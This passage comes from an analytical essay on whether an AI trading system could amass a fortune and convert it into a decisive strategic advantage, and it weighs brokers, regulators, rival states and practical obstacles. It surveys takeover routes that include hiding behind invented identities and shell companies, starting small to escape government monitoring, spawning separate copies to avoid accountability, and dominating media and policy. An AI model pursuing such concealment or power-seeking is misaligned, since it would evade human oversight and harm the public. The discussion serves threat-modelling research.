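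But this argument also explains how the rapid growth could end. Dealers who keep losing to a better-informed trader protect themselves by offering worse prices to everyone, and some of their customers then trade less. *Keeping capital is the challenge* predicts that powerful AI will encourage ordinary investors to buy diversified funds and hold them for the long term. Such investors give the forecaster very few chances to profit. Earning a spread on the remaining trades could be very profitable, but the income would depend on how much other people need to trade, so it would no longer grow with the forecaster's capital.

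### Brokers, regulators and rival states

The estimates so far assume that the forecaster is free to trade and keep its winnings. The best argument for this assumption is that it would start small. According to KatjaGrace, Bostrom thinks governments could easily monitor a very large AI project but might have trouble tracing a small one designed to be secret. At S = 2, a forecaster that starts with $1 million spends about half of its 6.9 years with less than $1 billion. It could also hide behind other names. Tegmark's research team uses thousands of accounts in the names of invented people and, later, a network of shell companies. Diegocaleiro suggests that an AI could create modified copies of itself that count as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they do.

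Christiano thinks force would work against the AI, because a state is much more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than such a firm is to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. Another of KatjaGrace's readers, TRIZ-Ingenieur, describes a hedge fund that secretly develops an AI skilled in hacking, reading business documents and trading. The fund's competitors would notice its success at once, and an insider-trading investigation would uncover what the fund was doing before the AI had time to learn the other skills it needed for world domination, such as influencing politicians.

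Regulators have already begun to study AI trading. RedMan (2025), in *IOSCO*, points to a report on AI by the international organisation of securities regulators, because several AI takeover scenarios depend on seizing the capital markets for money. Rival states might act before regulators do. pimpale cites the argument that a country which expects another to gain a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to sabotage the other's AI projects first, by cyberattack or even with weapons.

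The faster a forecaster's fortune grows, the less time all of these opponents have to act. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that brokers close its accounts or a state freezes its money. A forecaster with S = 2 then has about a 21% chance of getting through the 6.9 years it needs. With S = 3, it has a 50% chance of getting through 3.1 years, and with S = 5, a 78% chance of getting through 1.1. The true risk would surely rise as the fortune grew. A trader can easily hide $1 million, but other people will notice if it takes $500 billion from them in four months, even if it spreads the money over thousands of accounts.

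### From money to power

A forecaster that kept its trillion dollars would still have to turn the money into power. The nine cloud companies together invest nearly that much in a year, and none of them can override a major government.

Money might buy more power in the future. Today a rich person who wants to do something drastic needs the cooperation of thousands of employees, who can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do most jobs, a rich person could buy the work without needing their cooperation. Diegocaleiro's argument about armies also suggests that this person would need to control only the part of the world that matters most, rather than outspend all of it.

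Others doubt that wealth is the main obstacle. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that much of the discussion is superficial and ignores many practical difficulties. pimpale reports similar objections. A new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, it may not work properly with existing forces, and the victim may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. pimpale's list of possible routes to a decisive advantage includes drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons and the capture of industry, but not wealth alone.

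There are few historical examples of anyone buying such an advantage. Katja Grace's readers discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers and without much capital. Some readers credited superior technology and hostage-taking, while others pointed to disease and the many local people who joined the Spanish. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find local allies too, for example by advising one side in a war.

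An owner must also be willing to use its power. In the early Cold War, as pimpale recounts, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people who would die. An AI might not share his scruples. One of KatjaGrace's readers, though, doubted that a few bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the losses of 1941 and 1942.

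In *Potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*, Pinky plans to take over call centres, advertising, software and most of the media, and expects to have a few trillion dollars within a few years. Gaining control takes longer than making the money. Pinky then needs about five years to dominate the media and another five to control most government policy. Even that wouldn't be enough, because officials and managers would resist or distort its orders. Replacing them with robots would require factories, supply chains and power plants, and Pinky expects that for at least ten years it would be cheaper for humans to build these.
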